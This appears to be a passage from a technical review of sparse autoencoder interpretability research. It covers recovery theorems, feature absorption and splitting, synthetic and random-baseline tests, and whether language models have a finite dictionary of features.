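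Tang and colleagues' account of absorption is less convincing. They show that if some encoder has one latent for all dog breeds, another encoder can have one latent for border collies and another for the remaining breeds. The arrangement is therefore possible, but they don't show that training tends to produce it. The breeds are the atoms in this argument, so giving border collies their own latent is a step towards the true dictionary. If "dog" were an atom too, it would always occur with a breed, and the approximate loss would leave out "dog" and all the breeds.

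The paper's remedy, *feature anchoring*, adds a penalty that keeps some latents close to directions known in advance. On synthetic data with 1,000 atoms in 768 dimensions and about 10 active per sample, anchoring raised a TopK SAE's recovery of the unanchored atoms from 84.9% to 87.6%. This data is well outside the range where the approximation holds.

For real activations, the anchors have to come from labelled data. Tang and colleagues used the average embeddings of 30 image classes in CLIP, a model that embeds images and text. The share of classes with a closely matching latent rose from 0% to 24%. But class averages may not be atoms, and these weren't centred. They therefore share the direction of the average image, so anchoring latents to some of them could increase the latents' similarity to all the others.

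### Failures that more data can't fix

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, an ICML 2026 paper, studies the loss that an SAE would minimise with unlimited data. It finds that this loss can favour merged, split or absorbed features, so a better optimiser or a larger dataset would not necessarily help. Whether the loss favours a direction depends on how much of the remaining activation extends along it beyond the sparsity threshold.

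A single latent can lower the loss more by merging two atoms than by matching one of them. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, a latent with direction u can lower the loss on a sample y by (⟨u, y⟩ − λ/2)² if ⟨u, y⟩ > λ/2. Suppose two perpendicular atoms of strength 1 each occur alone in 10% of samples and together in 5%, and λ = 0.4. A latent along one of the atoms lowers the average loss by 0.096, and one halfway between them lowers it by 0.125.

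The choice also affects the next latent. Subtracting the merged latent's contribution from a sample with only the first atom leaves a remainder of (0.64, −0.36), and a latent fitted to that remainder has a cosine of 0.87 with the atom. Choosing two latents together to match the two atoms would raise the total reduction from 0.154 to 0.192. The paper similarly attributes absorption and some of the disagreement between seeds to the order in which latents take up parts of the activation.

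The number of related features that are active together can also determine which latents minimise the loss. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses child features that share a parent direction, each with its own perpendicular part of length α. Its objective adds a penalty of λ for every active latent. When c children are active, using one latent for each gives a loss of λc, while using only the parent's latent gives a penalty of λ plus an error of α²c. Using the parent's latent alone therefore gives a lower loss if λ is greater than α²c/(c − 1), which requires at least two active children.

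*C²R* (2026) states in a lemma that L1 penalties and TopK both strictly favour splitting and absorption when reconstruction is equally good. For L1, the argument resembles the one by Chanin and colleagues. But TopK doesn't penalise active latents within its limit, so it doesn't favour either if the limit is high enough for the true dictionary.

Training may also fail to reach the predicted optimum. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on data with 256 known features. Theory predicted that nested features would merge, but none did, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. Instead, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, using about ten times as many active latents as active features.

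The ICML paper also separates learning a feature's direction from learning when the feature is active. In Cui and colleagues' example, the SAE has the right directions but misses an active atom. Peng and colleagues' hierarchy theorem guarantees the right firing pattern for a child feature, but its direction can still be wrong. The ICML paper shows that the two goals coincide under special conditions, such as when one feature dominates the samples on which a latent fires.

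### Which assumptions came back

| | Chen and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | *Structured Event Regimes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Pr[j active given i active] far below 1/√m | Independent atoms | Any as stated, but the approximation needs rough independence | Recovery needs special structure, such as one dominant feature |
| Sparsity | Constant k | At most one active atom for full recovery | Well below one active atom on average | Enters through a threshold |
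| Frequencies | Similar, up to a power of log m | Equal | Can differ, below a shared maximum | Affect which directions the loss favours |
| Geometry | Random directions | Opposite pairs, polygons or cosines of at most zero | Any, but small overlaps for a low loss | Regular simplex in one special case |
| Coefficients | Non-negative, often strong | Non-negative, same distribution | Non-negative | Positive |
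| Optimiser | Simplified gradient descent from a random start | None, describes the optimum | None, describes optima and partial minima | None, describes the ideal loss |
| Assumptions tested on real activations | No, only the GBA variant's performance | No, only interpretability | No, only training loss and similarity to class averages | Analyses an idealised model |

The theorems in all four papers allow non-negative coefficients, which several classical proofs can't handle. Chen and colleagues also remove the need for a good starting dictionary and for independent strengths. But in place of the good starting dictionary, their method needs an enormous number of latents, and Tang and colleagues' method needs directions known beforehand. The limit on active atoms tightens from about √n in the classical proofs to a constant or even one. Two papers still assume a form of incoherence, one by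 taking the directions to be random and the other by ruling out positive cosines between them.

A theorem can also guarantee less than recovery of the atoms. Lu, Zhu and colleagues prove in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* that the best solutions of a modified SAE recover certain data spread over several manifolds (flat or curved surfaces), but knowing a surface doesn't determine a set of atoms.

None of these papers checked its assumptions on a language model's activations, but existing measurements bear on at least one of those assumptions. With 131,072 atoms, Chen and colleagues' limit on the conditional probability is about 0.3%. Peng and colleagues found nested pairs of latents in an SAE of that size that far exceed this limit, with one latent active in at least 70% of the samples that activate the other.

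## What do tests with known or random features show?

Researchers can test an SAE by generating activations from a known dictionary and checking whether the SAE recovers it. They can also remove the structure an SAE is supposed to find and check whether the SAE's scores drop. The toy models of absorption, hedging and wrong L0 also used known features, but at most a few dozen, so they provide little evidence about dictionaries of realistic size.

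### Larger dictionaries and unequal frequencies

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated samples with n = 768 and about 60 active atoms each. They combined four dictionary sizes with four power laws for the atoms' frequencies, with exponents (α) of 0 (all equally common), 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The rest of the setup was favourable. Atoms pointed in random directions and were active independently of each other, strengths were mostly between 0.6 and 1.6, and there was no noise. Each SAE had as many latents as there were atoms and was trained for five passes over a million samples.

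The table gives the average cosine between atoms and their matched latents. Two unrelated random dictionaries would score about 0.15. ConSDL is the paper's own method.

| Atoms | L1, α = 0 | TopK, α = 0 | ConSDL, α = 0 | L1, α = 1 | TopK, α = 1 | ConSDL, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
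| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

This setup violates several conditions of the classical theorems. With 60 active atoms, k is more than twice √n. All strengths are positive, training starts from random weights, and at α = 1 the frequencies are very unequal. ConSDL still scored at least 0.92 in all 16 settings, so these violations don't prevent recovery, even in combination, when atoms are independent and point in random directions.

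ConSDL recovered even rare atoms well. With 12,288 atoms and α = 1, the six most common atoms are active in every sample, while the rarest is active in about one of every 2,000, or roughly 490 times in the training data. Each atom in the rarer half appears fewer than 1,000 times. The average cosine across all atoms was 0.92, so the rarer half must have averaged at least 0.84, even if ConSDL recovered the other half perfectly. The bound Ruetz and Schnass proved would require far more data.

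TopK's score fell from 0.98 to 0.18 when only the size of the dictionary changed. ConSDL succeeded on the same samples, so they contained enough information to determine the dictionary. Crowding alone doesn't explain the failure either, because TopK recovered nearly all of 3,200 equally common atoms in 100 dimensions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. That is 32 atoms per dimension, compared with 16 in the largest dictionary here. Longer training might have helped the SAEs, because Choi and colleagues kept the number of samples fixed, so each atom in the largest dictionary appeared a quarter as often as in the smallest.

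Unequal atom frequencies lowered TopK's score in the two smaller dictionaries but doubled it in the largest, from 0.18 to 0.36. They probably make a few common atoms easy to learn, which helps when an SAE would otherwise learn almost nothing.

*Sanity Checks* also tested atoms that were active at unequal frequencies, from one sample in 16 to one in about 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the atoms, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered atoms were among the most common. If they were exactly the most common, TopK's 43% would account for about 99% of all the times an atom was active, and the other designs' 7 to 9% would account for 50 to 60%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the atoms in the dictionary and still recover most of those active in a typical sample.

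### Solving for the coefficients of each sample

ConSDL is a version of the classical alternating method. It has no encoder, and each training step has three parts:

1. For each sample, it looks for non-negative coefficients that minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty. It uses FISTA, a standard iterative solver.
2. To undo the penalty's shrinkage, it keeps the chosen latents and refits their strengths without the penalty.
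3. It holds the coefficients fixed and updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra penalty pushes two latents apart if they are active in the same sample and point in similar directions.

Solving for the coefficients only after training doesn't have the same effect. When Choi and colleagues kept a TopK SAE's decoder and replaced its encoder with FISTA, the correlation between estimated and true coefficients rose from 0.86 to 0.95 for 3,072 equally common atoms. For 12,288 atoms, the correlation stayed at 0.02 because the dictionary was already wrong. Accurate coefficients therefore seem to matter most during training, when they determine how the dictionary changes.

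But a stronger encoder isn't enough by itself. Matching pursuit SAEs, the step-by-step design that *From Flat to Hierarchical* proposed, scored 0.99 with 6,144 equally common atoms but only 0.17 with 9,216.

The refitting step also matters. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* had found that classical dictionary learning outperformed SAEs only up to about 1,000 features. On Pythia-160M, Choi and colleagues found that sparse coding without refitting left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead. Refitting removed all the dead latents but left about 3,200 near-duplicates, which the penalty on similar latents removed.

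### Consistency on real models

Choi and colleagues then trained ConSDL and six SAE designs on two language models and two vision models. They measured how well dictionaries from different seeds agreed, using the average cosine between matched latents and the correlation between their strengths. ConSDL averaged 0.84 for the cosine and 0.78 for the correlation, 18% and 36% above the average of the six SAE designs.

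The gains were smaller when ConSDL was compared with the best SAE design on each measure, at 1.9% and 13.3%. On Pythia-160M, ConSDL's directions were slightly worse than the best SAE's, and its strengths were only 1% better. But no single SAE design did well on both measures. Compared with TopK alone, ConSDL raised the average cosine from 0.74 to 0.85 on Pythia-160M and from 0.77 to 0.88 on GPT-2.

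Across the synthetic experiments, agreement between seeds predicted recovery well, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. There were exceptions for directions. With 12,288 atoms and α = 1, matching pursuit SAEs from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.60 with each other but only 0.19 with the true atoms. Their strengths hardly agreed (0.05), so checking both measures would have revealed the poor recovery.

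ConSDL's dictionaries agreed less on Pythia-160M (0.85 for directions and 0.77 for strengths) than in any of the synthetic settings, where the lowest values were 0.91 and 0.86. Real activations must therefore differ from the synthetic data in some way that lowers agreement. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may have more concepts, a stronger imbalance or concepts that aren't single directions.

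Correlation and hierarchy could also be responsible, since the synthetic data had neither. No atom implied another, so absorption couldn't occur, and related atoms such as "December" and "Christmas" didn't tend to overlap. ConSDL might absorb features in hierarchical data because it selects latents using an L1 penalty, which favours absorption. But its dictionary update omits that penalty, so the proofs about L1 SAEs don't directly apply.

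The latents ConSDL learned also still depended on the size of the dictionary. On Pythia-160M, the dictionary with 3,072 latents had one for plants that matched four latents in the dictionary with 12,288, including ones for plant species, crops and flowers. Across the four models, about half of the reproducible latents in the smaller dictionaries had at least two counterparts in the larger ones. The larger dictionaries also had a higher L0.

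These improvements require much more computing time. At the largest size on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about ten times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE, and 22 times as long to compute the coefficients afterwards.

### Adding correlation and hierarchy

*SynthSAEBench* generates data with both correlation and hierarchy. Some of its settings imitate measurements, while others are guesses.

| Property | Standard setting | Basis |
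|---|---|---|
| Size | 16,384 features in 768 dimensions | An average cosine of 0.15 between a feature and its nearest neighbour, roughly what the paper expects for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b |
| Length of activations | 28 on average | Matches one layer of Pythia-160M |
| Frequencies | Power law with exponent 0.5, from 40% down to 0.05% | Power laws in natural data, but no measured exponent |
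| Active features | 34 on average | Follows from the frequencies |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees with 85 features each, and at most one active child per parent | Chosen to imitate concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever" |
| Correlation | Weak random correlations between all features | No measurement |

According to the paper, nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of correlation, hierarchy and overlap. Its data is probably easier than real activations in some respects. The exponents measured in SAEs range from 1.00 to 1.20, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that Gemma-2-2b has about 200 active features.

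The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, so it can recover at most a quarter of the features. Among the five designs tested, Matryoshka SAEs recovered directions best. Their latents also detected their matched features best, with an F1 score of up to 0.88 (F1 is 1 if a latent fires whenever its feature is present and never otherwise). BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs came next. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but did poorly at both recovering directions and detecting features.

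Supervised linear classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. An SAE's encoder also applies a linear projection and then a threshold, so an encoder of this form can detect these features well. The SAEs' lower scores therefore come mostly from what they learn rather than from a limit on what a one-pass encoder can detect. The classifiers did have the advantage of labelled examples and individually tuned thresholds.

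The ranking of designs depends on who trains them. *Sanity Checks* trained four designs on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last. At an L0 of 100, the average cosine between features and latents was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. *SynthSAEBench* did not test plain TopK, used L0 values from 15 to 45, and gave its Matryoshka SAEs a special loss to revive dead latents. Because results are so sensitive to training details, a poor result for one implementation is weak evidence against the design.

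When the same features were represented in fewer dimensions, and so overlapped more, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered fewer features, while the other SAEs explained less of the variance. *SynthSAEBench* concludes that more expressive encoders may use random overlaps to reconstruct the data with the wrong directions. Choi and colleagues' results show the same risk. With 12,288 equally common atoms, matching pursuit explained 57% of the variance and TopK 40%, although both scored 0.18 on recovery. ConSDL avoided this problem in their data, but they didn't test it with fewer latents than atoms.

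Increasing the correlation between features slightly lowered F1 and had mixed effects on the recovered directions. The benchmark's correlations are mild, however, so stronger ones could still do more harm. Its formula for generating correlations gives a dependence ratio of about 1.7 for two features that are each active in 0.1% of samples and have a typical positive correlation. The strongest setting tested raises this to only about 2.3, while topics can easily produce ratios of 100.

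When feature strengths varied more, latents pointed more accurately along their features, but the F1 of their firing fell because weak activations were hard to distinguish from interference. This supports the earlier argument that weak coefficients mainly make it harder to identify which features are active.

The benchmark can't show how much hierarchy alone hurts the SAEs, because they also have too few latents. *SynthSAEBench* argues that this shortage is realistic, since SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than there are features. The benchmark is therefore useful for testing SAE designs, but it is a poor way to tell which violated assumption causes the errors. A cleaner experiment would give ConSDL and TopK as many latents as there are features, then add strict implications and strong correlations one at a time.

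### SAEs on untrained language models

Another test is to apply SAEs to models with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained SAEs on the same models before any training, and on trained models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a further control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector.

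The interpretability score again measured how well a language model could use a latent's description to judge when the latent fires. In many settings, SAEs on random models scored about as well as those on trained ones, and their reconstruction was similar. The control with changing token vectors scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger for small models, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model.

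A high interpretability score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found something the language model learned, though the SAE may still have found something real. In a random model, each token still has its own fixed vector. At the input, every activation is one of these vectors, so the data has a true dictionary with one active atom per sample. If the token vectors are also random, they are close to the random directions that many recovery theorems assume. An SAE that finds latents for individual tokens in the early layers of a random model is working correctly.

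Heap and colleagues offer a similar defence of SAEs themselves, suggesting that a random network may preserve or even amplify the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE might faithfully describe that simple computation. They also found that the range of tokens a latent fires on does distinguish random models from trained ones. Latents from random models mostly fired on one or a few specific tokens, whatever the layer. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

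They also mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suspect text is different because words already form a sparse code for meaning, whereas useful chess concepts needn't be rare. If so, a fair test on language models should focus on features that can't be inferred from the current token alone.

### SAEs with random parts

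*Sanity Checks* kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. The table compares BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. In the second row, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction during training.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
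|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a few latents identify labelled concepts, where 0.5 is chance. The editing test checks whether changing latents can make the model answer, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing its other answers about Paris. Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one that stayed near its random start.

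No single baseline matches the fully trained SAEs on every test, although the paper concludes that its baselines match them. The baseline that is best at editing is the worst at probing with five latents, and the one that is best at probing leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the trained SAE. Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. The experiment still shows that good scores on these tests are possible without learning the right directions.

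Some of the baselines are also less random than they seem. Interpretability and probing depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the versions with a restricted decoder still have a fully trained encoder. The decoder that stays near its random start can also learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that start, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.31 to such a feature, lowered the variance explained to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

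With a frozen encoder, a latent fires when the activation has a large enough component along a random direction. The probing test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, so the frozen encoder's score shows how well selecting among random directions can do.

SAEs could be defended on the grounds that groups of latents capture a concept together, even if no single latent does. *Sanity Checks* responds that when a classifier could use five latents, the best baseline's accuracy was only 3 to 8% lower than the trained SAE's. On Gemma's layer 12, though, the baseline's error rate was 20% and the SAE's was 15%, so the baseline made a third more errors. The paper also notes that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time, so a defence that relies on groups would undermine most uses of SAEs.

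TopK SAEs with random parts also did well on Gemma, but this isn't enough to show that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over to language models, as the paper infers. If the tests can't distinguish right from wrong directions, the random versions would score well even if the fully trained TopK SAE had found every atom.

Agreement between seeds should be a better test. If two SAEs started from different random directions and each tilted a latent towards the same feature as far as the 0.8 limit allows, the two latents would have a cosine of only about 0.36. Matched latents in the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.80, so most of them must have moved much further from their random starts.

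## Is there a finite dictionary to recover?

Every recovery theorem assumes a fixed list of m atoms. If a language model has no such list, there is nothing to recover, whether or not its activations meet the other conditions. Larger SAEs keep producing latents that smaller ones lack, which could mean that the list is very long or that it doesn't exist.

### The case for atoms

Peng and colleagues assume that a dictionary of m atoms exists and that every activation is a weighted sum of at most k of them, with nonnegative coefficients and no noise. They also require that no combination of up to 2k atoms is much shorter than its coefficient vector.

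Their uniqueness theorem shows that no other exact dictionary meeting the same condition on lengths can have a smaller k. It also shows that an exact dictionary with fewer than m atoms must use at least 2k of them on some activations.

The 2k comes from a counting argument. Each true atom can be written as a sum of the rival dictionary's atoms. Any k true atoms can occur together, so all the rival atoms needed for them must fit into one rival support. If rival supports have fewer than 2k members, each true atom can be paired with its own rival atom, so the rival dictionary has at least m atoms.

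If the atoms' directions are generic, as random ones are, the cost of leaving atoms out is much higher. A dictionary with m′ < m atoms then needs supports of at least

1 + (n − 1)(m − m′)/m.

With n = 3,072, saving 10% of the atoms means using more than 300 at once on some activations.

The theorem's *richness* condition requires every set of k atoms to occur, with strengths that vary enough within each set that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. With 131,072 atoms and k = 128, there are roughly 10⁴³⁹ such sets. Each set needs infinitely many activations, because any finite collection lies on finitely many lines. A model that reads texts of limited length has only finitely many inputs, so strictly speaking the condition never holds.

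Having only finitely many activations matters because a dictionary with one atom for each of them would have k = 1, which is lower than the true dictionary's k. The condition on lengths counts against such a dictionary, since similar texts would get nearly parallel atoms whose difference is close to zero. A version of the theorem for finite data might therefore be possible, but it would have to state how varied the data must be.

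### How many latents survive a change of size or data?

If atoms exist, SAEs of different sizes should keep finding the common ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron. They counted a latent as persistent if every larger SAE had a matching latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their decoder vectors. No two latents could share a match.

| Number of latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in another seed of the same size, Gemini |
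|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because each smaller SAE has to be matched against a greater number of larger ones. Still, in the Gemini SAE with 32,768 latents, retraining at the same size loses almost as many latents as moving to larger sizes. Most of the instability at that size therefore has little to do with splitting. The number of persistent Gemini latents also rises with SAE size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881.

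Peng and colleagues raised the L0 of the SAEs with 4,096 latents from 32 to 128 to match that of the largest SAEs. Persistence then fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

Their simulations measure persistence when a finite dictionary is known to exist. The simulated data had 4,096 atoms, with eight active per sample and frequencies based on a power law with an exponent of 1.6. About 94 to 96% of latents had a partner in every larger SAE with an activation correlation of at least 0.8. On the real embeddings, the corresponding figures for SAEs with 4,096 latents were 59.7% and 66.4%, even with the threshold lowered to 0.7. Part of the gap may come from the simulation's favourable conditions, which included the correct k and a steeper power law than the ones measured in SAEs.

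Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases and usually in about 1%. So similar overall variance across the collections doesn't by itself explain the overlap between SAEs. However, eight of the ten pairs of collections shared at least one source dataset.

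A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two latents the same, even though it is far above chance. The closest of 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically reach only 0.08. But if "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, a "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each. In the example with three colours and three shapes, each of the six basic latents could therefore be matched to a different one of the nine compound latents, and the test result would be perfect persistence even though every basic latent had disappeared.

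A stricter count excludes any pair in which either latent has a second partner above 0.7, so it would find no matches in that example. For the SAEs trained on different text, it gives 25 to 57%, almost the same as before, so ambiguous matches seem rare there. Correlations between activations provide another check, because *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* shows that directions can agree while firing patterns don't. By that measure, 22 to 61% of latents matched across collections.

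All of this evidence comes from embeddings, which are designed for comparing texts. The activations inside a generative model also carry the information used to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing those activations as a natural next step.

### The case against a canonical dictionary

Leask and colleagues define a *canonical* set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). They argue that SAEs don't find such a set. Their evidence comes from eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

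The evidence for incompleteness comes from moving latents between SAEs. In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

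Leask and colleagues converted one SAE step by step into the next larger size by adding such latents and then swapping groups of similar ones, and reconstruction improved on average at each stage. No size looked like a natural stopping point. The mean squared error fell by 18% when the number of latents doubled from 768 to 1,536, and still fell by 6% in the last doubling, from 49,152 to 98,304.

This is good evidence that the small SAEs are incomplete, but a large finite dictionary would produce the same result, because an SAE with 768 latents can't contain 100,000 atoms.

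The evidence against atomicity is a more serious challenge. It comes from the second SAE, which Leask and colleagues trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. With 2,304 latents, about four of them active per direction, it explained 55% of the variance in those directions, whereas four out of 2,304 random directions would explain less than a tenth. It split a latent for rugby into parts that included sports, words that start with R, and Ireland. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five in 73% of cases.

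But this decomposition may be incomplete. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" describe Max Planck as well as Albert Einstein, so something else must distinguish them. The second SAE was far too small to have a separate latent for each person, and the 45% of variance it left unexplained could include a direction specific to Einstein. The large SAE's latent would then combine that atom with several more general ones, as absorption predicts.

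Peng and colleagues interpret the relation between SAE sizes in the opposite way, treating the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms and describing latents in smaller SAEs as "molecules" made from them. One latent in a Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. A combination of 17 latents from the largest SAE reproduces its direction with a cosine similarity of 0.975, and the main latents in that combination each respond to a narrower meaning.

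One paper builds large-SAE latents out of small-SAE ones, and the other does the reverse. A good fit in either direction can't show which dictionary is more basic, because related dictionaries can often be written in terms of each other. The training settings are more informative. Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty on GPT-2 and kept L0 between 35 and 44 while the number of latents grew 128-fold. Both choices favor compound latents, even if the language model has atoms. Peng and colleagues used no L1 penalty and a higher L0 in their largest SAEs.

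Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical units exist. Their results show that larger SAEs of this kind are unlikely to find them.

### Why splitting can continue without end

Feature splitting was an early reason to doubt that there is a finite list of features. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded ordinary text. If every latent eventually splits like this, a larger SAE will always have a longer list.

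Dorrell shows that an L1 penalty leads to unlimited splitting whatever the data are made of. For example, the headline about a Wimbledon final had the activation (4, 1, 1, 1), made of two atoms with strengths 3 and 2. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of these strengths, which is 5. A single latent pointing in the direction of (4, 1, 1, 1) would reconstruct the activation equally well with a strength of only √19, or about 4.36. Replacing two active latents with a single one reduces the penalty in this way whenever their directions differ, so an SAE with spare latents lowers its loss by giving the combination its own latent.

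In the limit of a very wide dictionary, an SAE uses one latent for each ray (half-line starting at its bias) that contains data, so activations share a latent only if they lie on the same ray. The SAE uses no latent for activations within λ of the bias, where λ is the weight of the L1 penalty.

Dorrell also derives a stopping rule: when no activation has a reconstruction error longer than λ, further latents can't lower the loss. This rule doesn't set a natural level of detail, because an activation that used two latents with different directions would have an error longer than λ. The condition is therefore met only when every activation that uses any latent has a latent pointing in exactly its direction.

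This limit comes from the L1 loss and would appear even in synthetic data with five known atoms, as long as their strengths varied. Endless splitting in L1 SAEs is therefore not evidence against a finite dictionary. For a TopK SAE with a high enough L0, training on noiseless data does not favor endless splitting.

### Features that vary continuously

Another objection, which applies even to an ideal method, is that a model may represent continuous quantities, such as dates and temperatures, along a curve, as some models do with the days of the week.

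Michaud and colleagues use a version of the generative model in which each feature has its own subspace of one or more dimensions, and an activation is a sum of points from a few of these subspaces. The ordinary model is the special case where every subspace is a line.

Suppose a feature can take any value on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE may use only one latent for it at a time. With m′ evenly spaced latents, the error halfway between two neighbours is sin(π/m′). Keeping it below 0.1 takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. For a two-dimensional surface, such as a range of colours, cutting the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many latents. With 32 latents on the circle, neighbours already have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which exceeds any useful limit on coherence.

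If two latents can be active at once, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can represent every point on the circle exactly. The number of latents a curve needs therefore depends on how many can be active together. But rotating the three directions within the plane gives an equally good solution, so the data determine the plane and not which directions the dictionary contains.

Adding latents still lowers the L1 penalty, though the benefit shrinks quickly. At the worst point on the circle, the strengths add up to 1.41 with four latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.02 with 16, while the minimum is 1. This fits Michaud and colleagues' toy experiment, where covering the circle with more latents lowered the total loss only slightly.

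If a model has even one feature like this, and each of its values needs its own latent, m has no definite value until someone chooses a precision. The size of an SAE is then a poor measure of how many features it has found.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looked for such features in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that varied one quantity at a time, such as the day and time or a person's age. Weekdays formed a circle, ages and temperatures a line, years a helix and colours a curved surface. Moving an activation gradually from one weekday to the next changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the positions in between affect what the model does. But two separate atoms could also produce a smooth change if one weakened as the other strengthened.

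They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole curve to a chosen precision.
- **Shattering:** different latents cover separate stretches of it.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents cover it, with no small group that is enough.

The SAEs of five designs that they trained on Llama mostly showed dilution. For the average curve, adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions the curve occupies. A small part of this excess is unavoidable because latents can't be negative. A circle around the origin, for example, lies in two dimensions but needs at least three latents.

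The year looks like a continuous quantity but may have a finite, discrete code. Many SAEs had latents for the year's last digit, which fire once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. These latents don't look like ever finer divisions of a timeline. Ten last-digit latents and 20 decade latents would cover 200 years.

Peng and colleagues offer a similar defence of atoms. They recorded the strengths of 12 month-related latents from their largest Gemini SAE on all 366 dates. A plot of these strengths showed a curve like the one in the raw embeddings. Eight latents did the same for colours. The researchers chose the latents by inspection, so the result shows that a few latents can reproduce a curve, but not that they are its true atoms. Bhalla and colleagues would describe the same 12 latents as covering the curve piece by piece.

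The two accounts differ in the geometry they allow. Under the postulate of Peng and colleagues, no two activations can point in opposite directions. If they did, some positive combination of the two would be zero. Combining their coefficients with the same weights would then give a nonzero combination of at most 2k atoms with length zero, which the postulate forbids. This rules out a circle centred on the origin as the whole activation. A circle shifted from the origin is possible, for example if a general "weekday" feature is always active with it. Three linearly independent atoms could represent the shifted circle, but so could many other sets of three.

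Researchers could also measure how flat the circle is. A true circle lies in a plane, while 12 independent month atoms would spread dates over as many as 12 dimensions. Plots of the first two or three principal components don't show spread in the remaining dimensions.

### Between a fixed list and no list

The evidence also fits several intermediate views. One is that models share a stable core of common features and have an open-ended tail of rare ones. Human vocabularies are similar. Peng and colleagues point to the Swadesh list, a set of concepts such as "river", "knee" and "red" that nearly every language has a word for. But no language has a final list of words.

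Their comparison of the two embedding models fits this view. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini SAE had a partner in the Nemotron SAE with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. Larger SAEs had more matches, but the share of latents that matched generally fell. Both SAEs used embeddings of nearly the same texts, so some of the shared latents may reflect the texts more than the models. If a core exists, theorems that guarantee recovery of only the most common atoms could still apply to it, provided the tail is rare enough.

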